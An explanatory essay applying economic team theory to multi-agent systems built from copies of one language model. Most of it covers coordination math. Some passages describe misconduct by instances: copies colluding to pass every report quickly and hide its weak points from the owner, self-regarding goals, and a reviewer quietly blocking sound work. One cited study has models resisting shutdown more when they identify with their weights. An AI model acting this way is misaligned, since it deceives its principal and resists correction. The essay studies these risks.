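# Team theory and role-prompted copies of one AI model: do they share an objective?

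## What a team is, and why copies of one model are taken for one

Team theory is a branch of economics that studies organizations whose members all want the same thing but differ in what they know and what they decide. Economists use it to work out who should learn what and how each member should act on it. Jacob Marschak, an economist, began it in the 1950s with human organizations in mind. In recent years companies have also built organizations out of software, in which many running copies of one AI model divide a job among themselves. These copies are a team in Marschak's sense only if they still share an objective once each has its own job and its own material to read. People may take them for an unusually pure team because they are all the same program.

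### A consulting firm with one model on its staff

A small consulting firm might use one large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to generate text) for all the work below the owner. A client asks whether to build a second warehouse. One copy of the model acts as manager, planning the job and assigning the parts. A web searcher looks up rents, wages and rival companies' plans, a cost analyst turns the figures into an estimate, and a reviewer checks the draft and can send it back. Each of these is an *instance*, one running copy of the model. At the start, instances differ in their *role prompts*, the instructions that assign their jobs. As they work, they also come to differ in their *context*, which is all the text an instance can see when it acts: its role prompt, messages from other instances, documents it has opened, and its own earlier output. The web searcher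 may have forty pages on industrial rents in its context while the manager has a half-page summary of them.

The owner is the *principal*, the person or body on whose behalf the organization acts. The instances have a *shared objective* if they all rank the organization's outcomes in the same order, including outcomes that are uncertain. Suppose all four instances rank a correct report on time first, a correct report a week late second, and a wrong report last. They can still disagree about a draft that is ready today but has a one-in-ten chance of containing a serious mistake. The manager would send it, while the reviewer would rather take a week longer and be certain the report is correct. If both accept the one-in-ten estimate, they want different things, even though they rank the three certain outcomes the same way. An instance's objective, in this sense, is a pattern in its choices and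 implies nothing about an inner life.

Anthropic's Research feature is one working system of this kind. It uses teams of agents, including web searchers. Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* (2026) notes that such a system can put as many AI workers as it needs to work at once. The hard part is giving each worker a task that complements the others' tasks, which is an old problem in the economics of organizations.

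### The economists' definition

Roy Radner, who wrote the standard book on teams with Marschak, *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), defines a team in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* (2018) as decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs, but who control different decisions and may base them on different information. The consulting firm's instances have common interests if they share an objective. Common beliefs are the probabilities that members start from, before any of them has seen any information. The web searcher and the cost analyst will disagree about the likely rent once one has read the forty pages and the other has not. They can still be members of a team, because the disagreement would disappear if each saw what the other has seen.

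Team theory falls between the theory of individual decision under uncertainty and game theory. Individual decision theory has one chooser, with one set of preferences and one body of evidence. Game theory has several choosers with preferences of their own, so what each will do depends on what the others want. A team has several choosers with separate bodies of evidence, as a game does, but they share one set of preferences. The four instances in the firm would amount to a single decision-maker if they could all read everything freely, and they would be playing a game if the reviewer cared only about catching errors.

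According to Radner, team theory addresses two problems, how to allocate decisions and information among the members and how to find efficient decision rules for a given allocation. A decision rule assigns an action to each thing a member might observe. In the firm, someone must decide whether the cost analyst gets the pages on rents or only the summary, and what the analyst should assume when the summary has no figure for rent.

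Marschak introduced team theory because information is costly. Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, describes an inconsistency in how economists had discussed planning and markets. They justified decentralization by the cost of moving information, since without that cost an organization could send every fact about its resources and technology to one office and compute the best plan there in one step. Yet they looked for procedures that would keep messages to a minimum and still reach the plan that full information would have given. In one such procedure, a centre announces prices and the units reply with quantities until the two agree. An organization that pays for its messages should accept a somewhat worse plan in return for sending fewer of them, but the older models did not allow for this tradeoff. Arrow observes that they make sense only if information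 costs are infinitesimal but not zero.

Marschak took the opposite approach in work published from 1955 on. Team theory fixes the amount and channels of communication, so the cost of information appears as a limit on what members can share, and looks for the best result within that limit. Members use probabilities to make up for some of what they cannot learn. The cost analyst who has no figure for rent still knows roughly how often rents in the region are high, and can follow a rule that works fairly well across the likely cases.

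Arrow contrasts team theory with the price-and-quantity procedures, in which the parts of an organization only supply information to a central authority. The relevant facts eventually reach everyone in those procedures, so it hardly matters who makes the decisions. In team theory the differences in information never go away and the result comes from many separate decisions, so that, in Arrow's words, "the decentralization is real". The consulting firm is in the same position, because a context has a limited length and every page in it takes computation to process. The instance that writes the estimate will not have read most of what the other instances have read.

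An *agency model* assumes instead that the agent's goals differ from the principal's, and that the agent knows or does things the principal cannot see. A salesman on a fixed wage may prefer an easy week, and an employer who sees only the sales figures cannot tell idleness from weak demand. The usual remedies are pay that depends on results, audits and limits on discretion. All of them have drawbacks, and among members who truly share an objective they would produce no extra honesty or effort, since nobody has a motive to distort what they know. The choice of model therefore affects how one fixes a mistake. Suppose the cost analyst's estimate is too low. If the firm is a team, the analyst lacked a fact or misread one, and the firm needs better information or a better rule. If the analyst is an agent with its own goals, it may have had the fact and left it out because low estimates win approval,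 in which case sending it more documents will not help.

### Why copies look like a team

Team theory does not explain where a shared objective comes from. Employees also care about their careers, families and leisure, so for human organizations the shared objective was a simplifying assumption, useful for studying the effects of information in isolation. Copies of a program seem to share an objective automatically, and writers on artificial minds made that argument well before language models existed.

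The best-known version is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists goal coordination among ten advantages of digital minds over biological ones. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the excerpt. Bostrom argues that human groups are full of inefficiencies because it is nearly impossible to give all the members of a large group the same purpose, at least without drugs or genetic selection for docility. A "copy clan", which he describes as "a group of identical or almost identical programs sharing a common goal", would avoid this problem.

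That description combines two conditions: the programs are nearly identical, and they share a common goal. The common goal removes the coordination problem. Bostrom does not address in that passage whether nearly identical programs will in fact share a goal. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary for a reading group on the book, lists well-aligned goals among the things digital minds could have "as a result of this duplication", and so treats Bostrom's condition as an effect of copying.

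Bostrom's list also includes memory sharing. A billion copies of a program could synchronize their databases from time to time, so that every copy had whatever information any of them had gathered in the previous hour. If they synchronized completely and continuously, no copy would have information that the others lacked, and there would be no team problem to solve. With hourly synchronization, they would be a team in Radner's sense between updates.

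*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how copies might come to share a purpose and keep it. An emulation is software that imitates a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. A superorganism is a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same motives and loyalties. An employer could put copies through psychological tests and staged situations until their loyalties were clear, then make as many as the work required. Shulman grants that the copies' values might change as their experiences diverge. His remedy is to delete each copy after a short period of work and replace it with a fresh one from the same saved state. Members of a superorganism would accept being deleted. A state could staff its army, police and bureaucracy this way without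 ideological drift.

So on Shulman's account, copies agree at the moment of copying, and keeping them in agreement takes continual deletion. They also may not care about one another. Shulman considers an emulation that cares only about its own future selves and not about the siblings copied from the same ancestor. Such an emulation would want to retrain its descendants to care equally about each other, which would be unnecessary if copying alone had that effect. Instances of a language model are like fresh emulations in that they all start from the same stored parameters. But each instance reads its role prompt before it does anything else, so the manager and the reviewer already differ when they begin work.

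*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) discusses how an organization would benefit if its members shared a goal. It starts from the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 work, which showed that large groups of rational, selfish people have trouble obtaining even things that all of them want. One person's contribution makes a negligible difference, and each person benefits whether or not they contribute, so each is inclined to leave the effort to others. In Sotala's account, identical minds with one goal system would lose nothing to defection and would need no enforcement to prevent it. Sotala suggests that designers might achieve this by building minds that lack self-interest, but allows that uploads, which are human minds moved onto a computer, might cooperate no better than people do today.

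Jason Crawford, who writes on technological progress, has applied the idea to ordinary work. Human organizations put a lot of effort into training new employees and maintaining their performance. Crawford says a team of AI workers will be different because all of them will be copies of one trained model, which will apply its training consistently and never quit. This is a strong claim about skill and reliability, but equally skilled copies can have different objectives. If a buyer engages one copy of an excellent negotiator and the seller engages another, the two copies will be equally good at the job but will work against each other.

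The economist Robin Hanson, who has written at length about emulations, answered Shulman in the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*. Hanson argues that even agents with perfectly matched values can coordinate quite poorly, because so much else affects coordination. A team theorist would agree; the theory exists because most of the work of organizing remains even when everyone shares a goal. Hanson also doubts that values would stay matched. When the parts of a large system adapt to different local circumstances, their values may change separately, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. Using only short-lived copies of a single original avoids this, but the copy that is best on average over many tasks may be much worse at each of them than a specialist, and there may be no easy way to merge what the specialists have learned back into one mind. Hanson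 concedes that in some range of tasks, workers copied from one intensively trained emulation would agree on values more easily and so coordinate a bit better. That concession easily covers a firm of four instances, but Hanson resists extending it to very large organizations.

### The objection from role theory

Hanson's copies grow apart gradually through experience, but role theory, a framework from social psychology and sociology, suggests that they could differ from the first day. It holds that much of what people do around others depends on socially constructed roles, such as teacher or parent, which carry expectations and exist independently of the people who fill them. A person can be combative with colleagues and meek with parents on the same day. Other people's expectations help keep a person in a role. If a school bully is kind for a week, classmates will still see a bully, and a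 bully who declines a fight may end up worse off. The same child may be obliging on a basketball team where the other children don't expect bullying.

In informal game theory terms, each setting has its own equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no player gains by being the only one to change. Players who begin in identical positions can still end up with one dominant and another deferential, and being copies of one model does not prevent this. Instances prompted as manager and reviewer, each responding to the other as its role suggests, could settle into habits that the model would not show if it worked alone.

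Language models have a further reason to vary with their roles. A model's *persona* is the character it presents under a given prompt, with its own pattern of choices, and one model can present many personas. Anthropic connects this with how models learn, because predicting text well requires a model to pick up patterns of thought, including models of the agents who appear in the text. One of its examples is a story completed by a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had been through only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Linda hopes that David, a former colleague, will recommend her for a vice-president's job that he has been quietly pursuing himself. To continue the story sensibly, one set of parameters has to keep track of what both characters want, although only one of them can get the job. The same parameters can therefore produce characters with opposed goals.

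So testing one instance alone under one prompt may poorly predict how the same model behaves in another role or among other agents. The frequent replacement Shulman described would keep each persona close to its starting point. It would also have the drawback Hanson saw for emulations, because agents that never adapt to one another lose much of the expected benefit of a varied group.

Still, role theory deals mainly with behaviour, and members of a team ought to behave differently from one another. A reviewer who distrusts every figure and an analyst who commits to a best guess may both be doing what the owner would want from someone in that job. The bully who is kind on the basketball court may want the others' respect in both places and may have found that different conduct earns it. The instances would stop being a team if one of them changed how it ranks outcomes. A reviewer that holds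 back a sound report, when it knows that the owner would accept the risk and send it, has a goal of its own. From outside, this can look just like diligence. Telling the two apart requires choices in which the best option for succeeding in the role differs from the best option for the firm.

That leaves three possibilities for the consulting firm. Its instances may be a team that ranks outcomes as the owner does, so that a bad report results from a missing fact or a mistake. Their roles may instead give them different goals, so that the analyst tries to get the estimate approved, the reviewer tries to find errors in it, and each words its messages to serve its own goal. Or they may agree completely with one another on something the owner does not want, such as passing every report quickly and keeping quiet about its weak points. They would then still satisfy Radner's definition, which requires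 the members to have common interests but does not require anyone else to share them.

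## How a team decides when its members know different things

Even if the consulting firm's instances form a team and rank outcomes as the owner does, they still act on different information, so the firm's results depend on how each instance uses the information it has. Team theory treats the choice of how each should act as a mathematical problem with a definite answer, though the answer is often hard to find.

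### The team problem

In a team problem, the state of the world is everything that affects the outcome and that the members do not control. For the warehouse, the state includes rents, wages and future demand for storage. The members begin with the same probabilities for the possible states. Each member then observes something about the actual state before acting, and the *information structure* is the rule that determines who observes what. Each member takes an action, and everyone has the same payoff, which depends on the state and on all the actions together.

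A team can choose a decision rule for each member in advance, but not the actions themselves, because the right actions depend on what the members will observe. In Arrow's formulation, the problem is to choose all the rules jointly to maximize the expected payoff (the average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities). The rules must satisfy what Arrow calls informational feasibility, meaning that a member's action can depend only on what that member knows. This problem is harder than ordinary optimization over numbers because its unknowns are whole functions.

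An instance of a language model follows a decision rule in this sense. Its parameters and role prompt determine how it responds to the rest of its context, so a developer who rewrites the role prompts is trying different rules. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, but a team gains nothing from randomness itself. Yüksel and Saldi (2016) prove in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* that when no member's action affects what another observes, random draws cannot improve on the best fixed rules, even if all the members see the same draws.

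Mahajan and Yüksel, in *Team Decision Theory*, give an example that can be solved by hand. The world is in one of three states, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The first member can tell only whether it is state 1, and chooses up or down. The second can tell only whether it is state 3, and chooses left or right. With two possible observations and two actions, each member has four possible decision rules, so there are sixteen pairs to compare. In the best pair, the first member chooses up in state 1 and down otherwise, while the second chooses left in state 3 and right otherwise. The team then loses 0, 1 and 0 in the three states, for an expected loss of 0.3. A single person who saw the state could do no better, because 1 is the lowest loss available in state 2. Neither member can identify state 2, but their rules still produce the best combination of actions when it occurs. Dividing the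 information does not increase the expected loss in this example, but it usually does.

### Rules that no single member can improve

Comparing every combination of rules soon becomes impractical, so theorists use an easier test. They check whether any one member could raise the team's payoff by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. If no member could, the rules are *person-by-person optimal*. As Yüksel and Saldi note, this is the same condition as a Nash equilibrium in game theory. A team's best rules always pass the test, because if one member could raise the payoff by changing its rule, the rules would not be the best.

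Arrow uses the test to simplify a problem about allocating resources. Several managers each know the supply of one resource. A joint product needs equal amounts of all the resources, and each resource also has a less valuable use of its own. If every manager knew all the supplies, each would contribute an amount equal to the smallest one. Arrow looks for the best rule when managers lack this information by taking one manager and treating the others' rules as given. That manager should contribute everything up to a fixed ceiling and put the rest to the other use. The same argument holds for every manager, and Arrow then shows that all the ceilings must be equal, so finding the best set of rules only requires finding one number.

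A rule can be person-by-person optimal without being the best rule for the team. Suppose two instances must each write part of a report in format A or B. The firm gains 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Both choosing B is person-by-person optimal, because an instance that switched alone would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0. The instances can therefore keep choosing B indefinitely, even though both rank the A outcome higher. Rewards and audits would not fix this, but a line in each role prompt specifying format A would.

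Radner found conditions under which a team cannot get stuck in this way. They appeared in 1962 in the published version of Radner and Marschak's working paper *Team Decision Problems* (1955), and *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* (Ui, 2008) restates them. The payoff must be concave in the members' actions, meaning that a plan halfway between two others has a payoff at least as high as the average of theirs. It must also be differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly. The expected payoff must have a finite upper limit, and small changes to the rules must not make it infinite. No member's action may affect what another member observes. Under these conditions, if no member can gain by slightly adjusting its own action, given what it has observed, the rules are the best the team can have.

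The reason is geometric. With two members, the expected payoff is like the height of a hill on which one can move the team only north–south and the other only east–west. If the hill is smooth, its slope in any diagonal direction is a combination of the slopes in those two directions, so a spot that is level along each member's direction is level in every direction. If the hill is also concave, a level spot is the summit.

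The choice of formats does not meet the conditions because there is no action halfway between A and B, and letting the instances choose at random does not create one. If both toss a fair coin, the expected payoff is 0.75, below 1.5, the average of the two outcomes in which they agree. Those two outcomes are separate peaks, with lower payoffs between them. Arrow's problem shows why smoothness matters too. Output there equals the smallest amount that any manager hands over, so the function is concave but has a kink. If all the managers hand over nothing, none of them can produce any output by contributing alone, so keeping everything back passes the person-by-person test even though they would all do better by increasing their contributions together.

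Teams and games use the same test, so passing it does not show that the members share an objective. Ui describes a firm whose members split the value they produce equally, while each bears the cost of their own effort. Their goals differ because each would like the others to work harder. But their equilibria are the same as those of a team whose payoff is one member's share of the value minus everyone's costs. If the firm had two members, they would behave like a team that valued output at half its worth to the firm.

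### Two chapters about one warehouse

A numerical example shows what divided information costs and how the best rules respond to it. Two of the firm's instances each write a chapter of the warehouse report. The cost analyst recommends a size for the building on the basis of rents and wages, and the web searcher recommends one on the basis of demand. Sizes are in thousands of square metres above or below the client's original plan. Let θ1 be the size that the cost evidence supports, θ2 the size that the demand evidence supports, and d1 and d2 the sizes that the two chapters recommend. The owner's loss is

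(d1 − θ1)² + (d2 − θ2)² + 2δ(d1 − d2)².

The first two terms penalize each chapter for departing from its own evidence. The last term penalizes disagreement between the chapters, with weight δ, which is 1 here. Before reading anything, both instances treat θ1 and θ2 as independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Both aim to keep the whole sum low, including the other's term. An instance that gave its own chapter extra weight would have a partly different objective.

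This loss is smooth and convex, which for a loss corresponds to a concave payoff, so Radner's theorem applies. It is enough to find rules that neither instance can improve alone. The analyst does not necessarily know d2, so it has to use E[d2], its expectation of d2 given what it has read. Differentiating the loss with respect to d1 and setting the result to zero gives

3·d1 − 2·E[d2] = θ1,

and the searcher has the same equation with the labels exchanged.

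If both instances have read everything, E[d2] is d2. Solving the two equations gives d1 = 0.6·θ1 + 0.4·θ2 and d2 = 0.4·θ1 + 0.6·θ2. Each chapter differs from its own evidence by 0.4 of the gap between θ1 and θ2, and from the other chapter by 0.2 of that gap. The loss is then 0.16 + 0.16 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.4 times the squared gap. The squared gap averages 2, so the expected loss is 0.8.

If the instances exchange no messages, the analyst cannot infer anything about θ2 from θ1. Under the best rules the average of d2 is zero, so the analyst's equation reduces to 3·d1 = θ1. Each instance should therefore move only a third of the way from the original plan to the size its own evidence supports. If both put a weight of *a* on their own evidence, the expected loss is 2(1 − *a*)² + 4*a*², which reaches its minimum of 1.33 at *a* = 1/3.

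| What the instances do | Loss from departing from evidence | Loss from disagreement | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| One tells the other, both use the best rule | 0.76 | 0.30 | 1.07 |
| No messages, weight 1/3 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| No messages, weight 0.6 | 0.32 | 1.44 | 1.76 |
| Both keep the original plan | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
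| Each follows only its own evidence | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The value of full communication is about 0.53, the difference between 1.33 and 0.8. The owner should let the instances read each other's evidence only if the burden of doing so, in the same units, is no greater than this. A one-way message is worth half as much, about 0.27. These values depend on how closely the chapters have to match. For any δ, the value of full communication is 8δ² / ((1 + 2δ)(1 + 4δ)). It is zero when the chapters can disagree freely, under 0.05 when δ is 0.1, and close to 1 when δ is very large.

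Following one's own evidence exactly is the worst policy in the table. It produces twice the loss of ignoring all the evidence and keeping the original plan, even though each chapter would be faultless if read alone. The instances share an objective in every row, so the differences between rows come only from their information and their rules.

The row with a loss of 1.76 comes from a natural mistake. Each instance uses the rule that is best under full information, with weights of 0.6 on its own evidence and 0.4 on the other's, and replaces the value it does not know with the average, zero. This substitution is often correct for a single decision-maker with quadratic loss. Gattami, in *Deterministic Team Problems with Signaling* (2011), recalls that control theorists believed it was correct for teams too, until Radner's solution showed otherwise. The weight of 0.6 makes sense only if the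 other chapter also shifts toward it. An instance that has not seen θ1 does not make that shift, so the analyst's confident recommendation mostly adds to the disagreement. Moving from 0.6 to 1/3 lowers the loss by 0.43 without any messages, which is nearly as much as full communication would then lower it.

An instance's best rule can change even when its own information does not. Suppose the searcher sends θ2 to the analyst and hears nothing back. The searcher's best weight on its own evidence still rises from 1/3 to 0.6, because the analyst can now adjust to that evidence. If the searcher kept the old weight, the message would reduce the loss by about 0.15 instead of 0.27. A developer who gives one instance access to another's notes may therefore need to rewrite both role prompts.

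Each member also has to consider what its own evidence implies about the other's. If θ1 and θ2 were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, a high θ1 would suggest a high θ2 and therefore a high d2. The best weight without messages would then be 1/2.

Free information never makes a team worse off if the team can choose new rules for using it, because members could always ignore it. Ui points out that extra information can leave members worse off when they have different goals. Even in a team, the kind of information matters when members cannot read everything. Ui discusses Crémer's 1990 result that, in teams with quadratic payoffs, giving all members the same evidence is better than giving each member independent evidence exactly when their actions are complements. Actions are complements when a higher choice by one member makes a higher choice by the other more worthwhile. Chapters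 that have to match are an example.

### When actions carry information

Theorists call a team static when no member's action affects what another observes, as in the warehouse example. In a dynamic team, an action affects the outcome directly and also changes what later members know. Much of the firm's work is dynamic. The searcher writes a summary, the analyst bases an estimate on it, and the reviewer reads the analyst's draft.

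Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, used a team of only two to show how much this changes the problem. The first member sees a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and can move it to a new value, for a penalty proportional to the square of the distance. The second sees the new value plus random noise and has to guess the new value, for a penalty equal to the square of the error. Both want the total penalty to be low. Some theorists had conjectured that when the system is linear, the penalties are quadratic and the noise is normal, as they are here, the best rules would also be linear, with each action a multiple of the observation plus a constant. Existing proofs covered only a single controller with perfect memory.

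In Witsenhausen's alternative, the first member moves every positive number to one fixed positive value and every negative number to the matching negative value. If these two values are far apart compared with the noise, the second member can nearly always tell which one it is looking at. As the penalty for moving a number shrinks and the starting numbers spread out in proportion, the expected cost of this rule tends to about 0.404, while that of the best linear rules tends to 1. The gain is also large in less extreme cases. In one example from Başar's *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample* (2008), the best linear rules have an expected cost of 0.900 and a nonlinear pair has one of 0.5203.

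The first member's action works as a code. At the firm, the searcher might round every demand estimate to one of a few agreed values so the analyst can recover the intended figure from a muddled summary. Rounding makes each estimate slightly less accurate, but the analyst misreads fewer of them. An owner who did not know about the convention would see only the lost accuracy and might wonder whether the searcher was careless.

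Witsenhausen proved that a best pair of rules exists but did not find it. The function the team minimizes is not convex in the rules and in general has many local minima, so gradually improving a pair of rules can fail to reach the best one. When Başar reviewed the problem forty years later, nobody had found a formula for the best rules. Başar also solved a version in which the first member is still penalized for moving the number but wants the second to guess badly. That game has a unique solution, in which both rules are linear. The problem is easier to solve when the two members have opposed objectives, presumably because a member that wants to mislead the other has no reason to use a code the other can read.

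The original difficulty also disappears if members pass on what they know when they act. *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems* (Aziz and Pakniyat, 2012) summarizes a 1972 result by Yu-Chi Ho and K'ai-Ching Chu. If every member whose action affects what a later member observes also passes on to that member everything it knew when it acted, the team is equivalent to a static one, and with quadratic costs and normal noise the best rules are linear again. An analyst who received the searcher's forty pages along with the summary would not need a code. But the analyst would then have a longer context, which the firm was trying to avoid when it divided the work.

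### How hard the best rules are to find

A static team can be hard to optimize too. *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1985) proves that finding the best rules is NP-hard even for two members with two actions each, when every outcome is scored either 0 or 1. Most complexity theorists believe that no method can always solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

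One problem in team theory resembles two reviewers who read different evidence and each vote yes or no on a report, which goes out only if both approve. If each reviewer might see any one of twenty pieces of evidence, each has 2²⁰ possible decision rules, about a million, so there are about a trillion pairs of rules. The search is much shorter if the reviewers' evidence is independent given whether the report is sound. Each reviewer then needs to consider only 21 rules, which differ in how strongly the evidence must point to a fault before the reviewer objects, and 441 pairs remain. Two instances of a model reading overlapping web pages would not usually meet this condition. Without it, finding the best pair of rules is hard even if one reader with both pieces of evidence could always tell whether the report was sound.

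Tsitsiklis and Athans trace the difficulty to the lack of concavity. Person-by-person optimal rules are relatively easy to find, but no simple test shows whether they are the best for the team. It is also generally hard to determine whether the members can reach a satisfactory result without communicating. Tsitsiklis and Athans therefore suggest allowing some messages that may turn out to be unnecessary, because this can greatly reduce the computation needed to design the rules. The figure of 0.53 in the warehouse example leaves out this benefit of communication. A year later, *Intractable Problems in Control Theory* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1986) showed that a version of Witsenhausen's problem with a finite number of possible values is NP-complete, which explained why attempts to solve it by computer had failed.

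The problem gets harder when members act repeatedly and the state changes in response. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues compare such teams with single decision-makers in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002). An algorithm can find the best plan in polynomial time for one decision-maker who always sees the full state. If that decision-maker sees only part of the state, the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. With two decision-makers, the problem is among the hardest in a still larger class, NEXP, and provably no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. This holds even if the two members could work out the exact state by combining what they see at each step.

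The proof uses a puzzle in which two agents are each given one square on an enormous board and must name a tile for it. Neither knows which square the other has. If the squares are neighbours, the tiles must match, and if both agents have the same square, they must name the same tile. The agents can be sure of success only if they agree beforehand on a single plan that assigns a tile to every square, and finding a plan that satisfies both rules can be extremely hard.

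These are worst-case results about finding the best rules. A team can often do well with rules that are merely good, and Tsitsiklis and Athans recommend looking for approximate solutions. But the results do mean that the consulting firm's owner cannot infer from a badly coordinated report that the instances have different objectives, since even members with identical objectives may have no practical way to find the best rules.

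## What copies of one model have in common, and what they need not

Nor can the owner infer that the instances share an objective from the fact that they run the same program.

### One policy, three kinds of sameness

A language model acts as a single *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action given the text in its context. Write π(a | r, c) for the probability that an instance takes action a when its role prompt is r and the rest of its context is c. Every instance in the consulting firm uses the same π, but each has a different r, so their decision rules can differ as much as the habits of two employees.

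People who call such instances identical may mean that they have the same weights (the stored parameters), so π is the same function for all of them. They may also mean that the prompts state the same goal in the same words, or that the instances rank outcomes, including risky ones, in the same order. The instances can be a team only if they share a ranking, which neither the same weights nor the same wording guarantees. The copies that negotiated for a buyer and a seller had the same weights but opposed rankings. Two models from rival companies could form a team if both ranked outcomes as the firm's owner does.

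The same wording can easily give copies different goals. "Get the report accepted" describes the same outcome for every copy, while "Get your section accepted" describes a different outcome for each. The second is a *self-regarding goal*, one that concerns the holder's own results.

### When each instance wants its own section accepted

Suppose two instances with the same weights and the same prompt each write a section of a report, and each has the goal "my section is accepted". Each has time to check the figures that both sections use or to polish its own section, but not both. The probability that the owner accepts a section is 20%, plus 30 percentage points for each instance that checks the figures, plus 40 percentage points if the section's author polishes it. The table gives each section's chance of acceptance, with the first instance's section listed first.

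| | Second instance checks | Second instance polishes |
|---|---|---|
| First instance checks | 80%, 80% | 50%, 90% |
| First instance polishes | 90%, 50% | 60%, 60% |

Each instance raises its own section's chances by 10 percentage points if it polishes instead of checking the figures, whatever the other does. So both polish, and each section has a 60% chance, although each would have had an 80% chance if both instances had checked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by a choice that leaves both worse off when both make it.

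If both instances instead want as many sections accepted as possible, there is no dilemma. The expected number of accepted sections is 1.6 if both check, 1.4 if one does and 1.2 if neither does, so checking is the better choice whatever the other instance does. Only the goal differs between the two cases, since the weights, the evidence and the available actions are the same.

Copies might still escape the dilemma without a shared objective. An instance could reason that its partner runs the same policy on nearly the same text and will probably reach the same decision, so the choice is between 80% for both and 60% for both. Game theorists call this reasoning superrationality. If an instance thinks its partner will match its choice with probability p, its section's chance is 50 + 30p percent if it checks and 90 − 30p percent if it polishes, so checking is better when p is above two-thirds.

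*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives evidence that some models reason like this. The study gave models a score for how similar another agent was to them, and a separate model searched their written reasoning for 17 possible justifications. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, and appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning. Arguments from group welfare remained mostly absent, while every model treated its own payoff as an important consideration in every scenario. Some models, including GPT, tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker they could not influence, and defected even at 100% similarity.

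So two copies can cooperate while each pursues its own payoff. This cooperation depends on p, which falls as the instances' prompts and contexts diverge, as they do under a division of labour. By contrast, an instance that wanted as many sections accepted as possible would check the figures even if its partner were a different model.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether a model plays differently when it faces itself. They used a public goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma where players choose an amount instead of one of two options. In each of 20 rounds, every player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6 and the players split it equally. In a group of four, a player who contributes one point gets 0.4 back and loses 0.6, while the group gains 0.6. Players who all wanted a high group total would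 contribute everything in every round, no matter who the others were.

In the first two studies, Long and Teplica paired different models and falsely told some of them that they were playing against themselves. This changed contributions by up to 4 points in the first study. Most models gave less when told this under a prompt to prioritize collective welfare, and more under a prompt to prioritize their own payoff. The third study used four real copies of each model, given the same prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 with the collective prompt gave up to about 2.5 points more when told it was playing itself, and Qwen3 with the selfish prompt gave up to 2.5 points more. Llama 4 Maverick with the selfish prompt gave less, and GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Seven of the twelve comparisons were significant.

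The direction of the effect is therefore inconsistent, and it is hard to say why because the third study also changed the group size and the wording. But the label did have an effect, which is evidence against a shared objective, because members who all valued the group total would ignore it. With a neutral prompt that only explained the rules, contributions by four copies of Llama 4 fell towards zero whether or not they knew they were copies. However, those rules described the points a player kept as its own, which hints at a self-interested goal.

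The meaning of "my section" also depends on what "I" refers to. If an instance used "I" for every running copy of its weights, either section would be "mine", and the self-regarding goal would be close to a shared one. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) asked five open-weight models whether a second deployment with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences was the model itself. Fewer than 1% of the answers were yes.

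Hao and Ho then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues that gave "I" a particular meaning but contained no preferences or intentions. Versions trained to identify with their weights, their goal or their preferences called the identical deployment "me" in 70%, 80% and 83% of answers, respectively. The figure was 39% for versions trained to identify with their whole model family and 0% for those trained to identify with a single running process.

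The new meaning also changed what the models would approve. In one scenario, the current deployment would be shut down and its work passed to a substitute. Before training, the models approved 47% of the time if the substitute was a copy and 58% if it was an unrelated model, so they did not favour copies. Versions that identified with their weights approved 74% of the time for a copy and 18% for an unrelated model. The models were choosing among listed options in hypothetical situations, and Hao and Ho did not test whether the versions would share work or credit. The results still show that a model can have very different attitudes to a copy with identical weights, and that a little training is enough to move it from one attitude to another.

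### Copies that have to divide the work

Even copies with a perfectly shared objective can have trouble dividing tasks because they are identical, a problem that employees seldom face. Suppose the firm needs two tasks done, a search for rents and a search for wages, and starts two instances with identical prompts and contexts and no way to exchange messages. Since π and its inputs are the same for both, each chooses rents with the same probability p. If their random draws are independent, they cover both tasks with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. If the model always picks its most probable action, both choose the same task every time.

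The problem grows quickly with the number of copies. When four copies choose among four tasks, the best they can do is pick each task with probability 1/4. Of the 4⁴ = 256 equally likely combinations, 4! = 24 cover all the tasks, which is 9.4%. For ten copies and ten tasks, the figure is 0.036%. If each instance's prompt includes a different number and the policy assigns task 1 to instance 1, task 2 to instance 2 and so on, the instances always cover every task. In team theory, these numbers are information that each member observes and the others do not. They don't change the instances' objectives, so a role prompt can be useful to a team purely as a label.

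*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies teams whose members must use the same strategy. In one example, two self-driving taxis can each serve a group going home or a group going to work. The team earns 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. The best strategy that both taxis can share is to toss a fair coin, which earns 1.5 on average. If one taxi switches to always serving the group going home while the other keeps tossing its coin, the average is still 1.5, and it reaches 2 only if both change.

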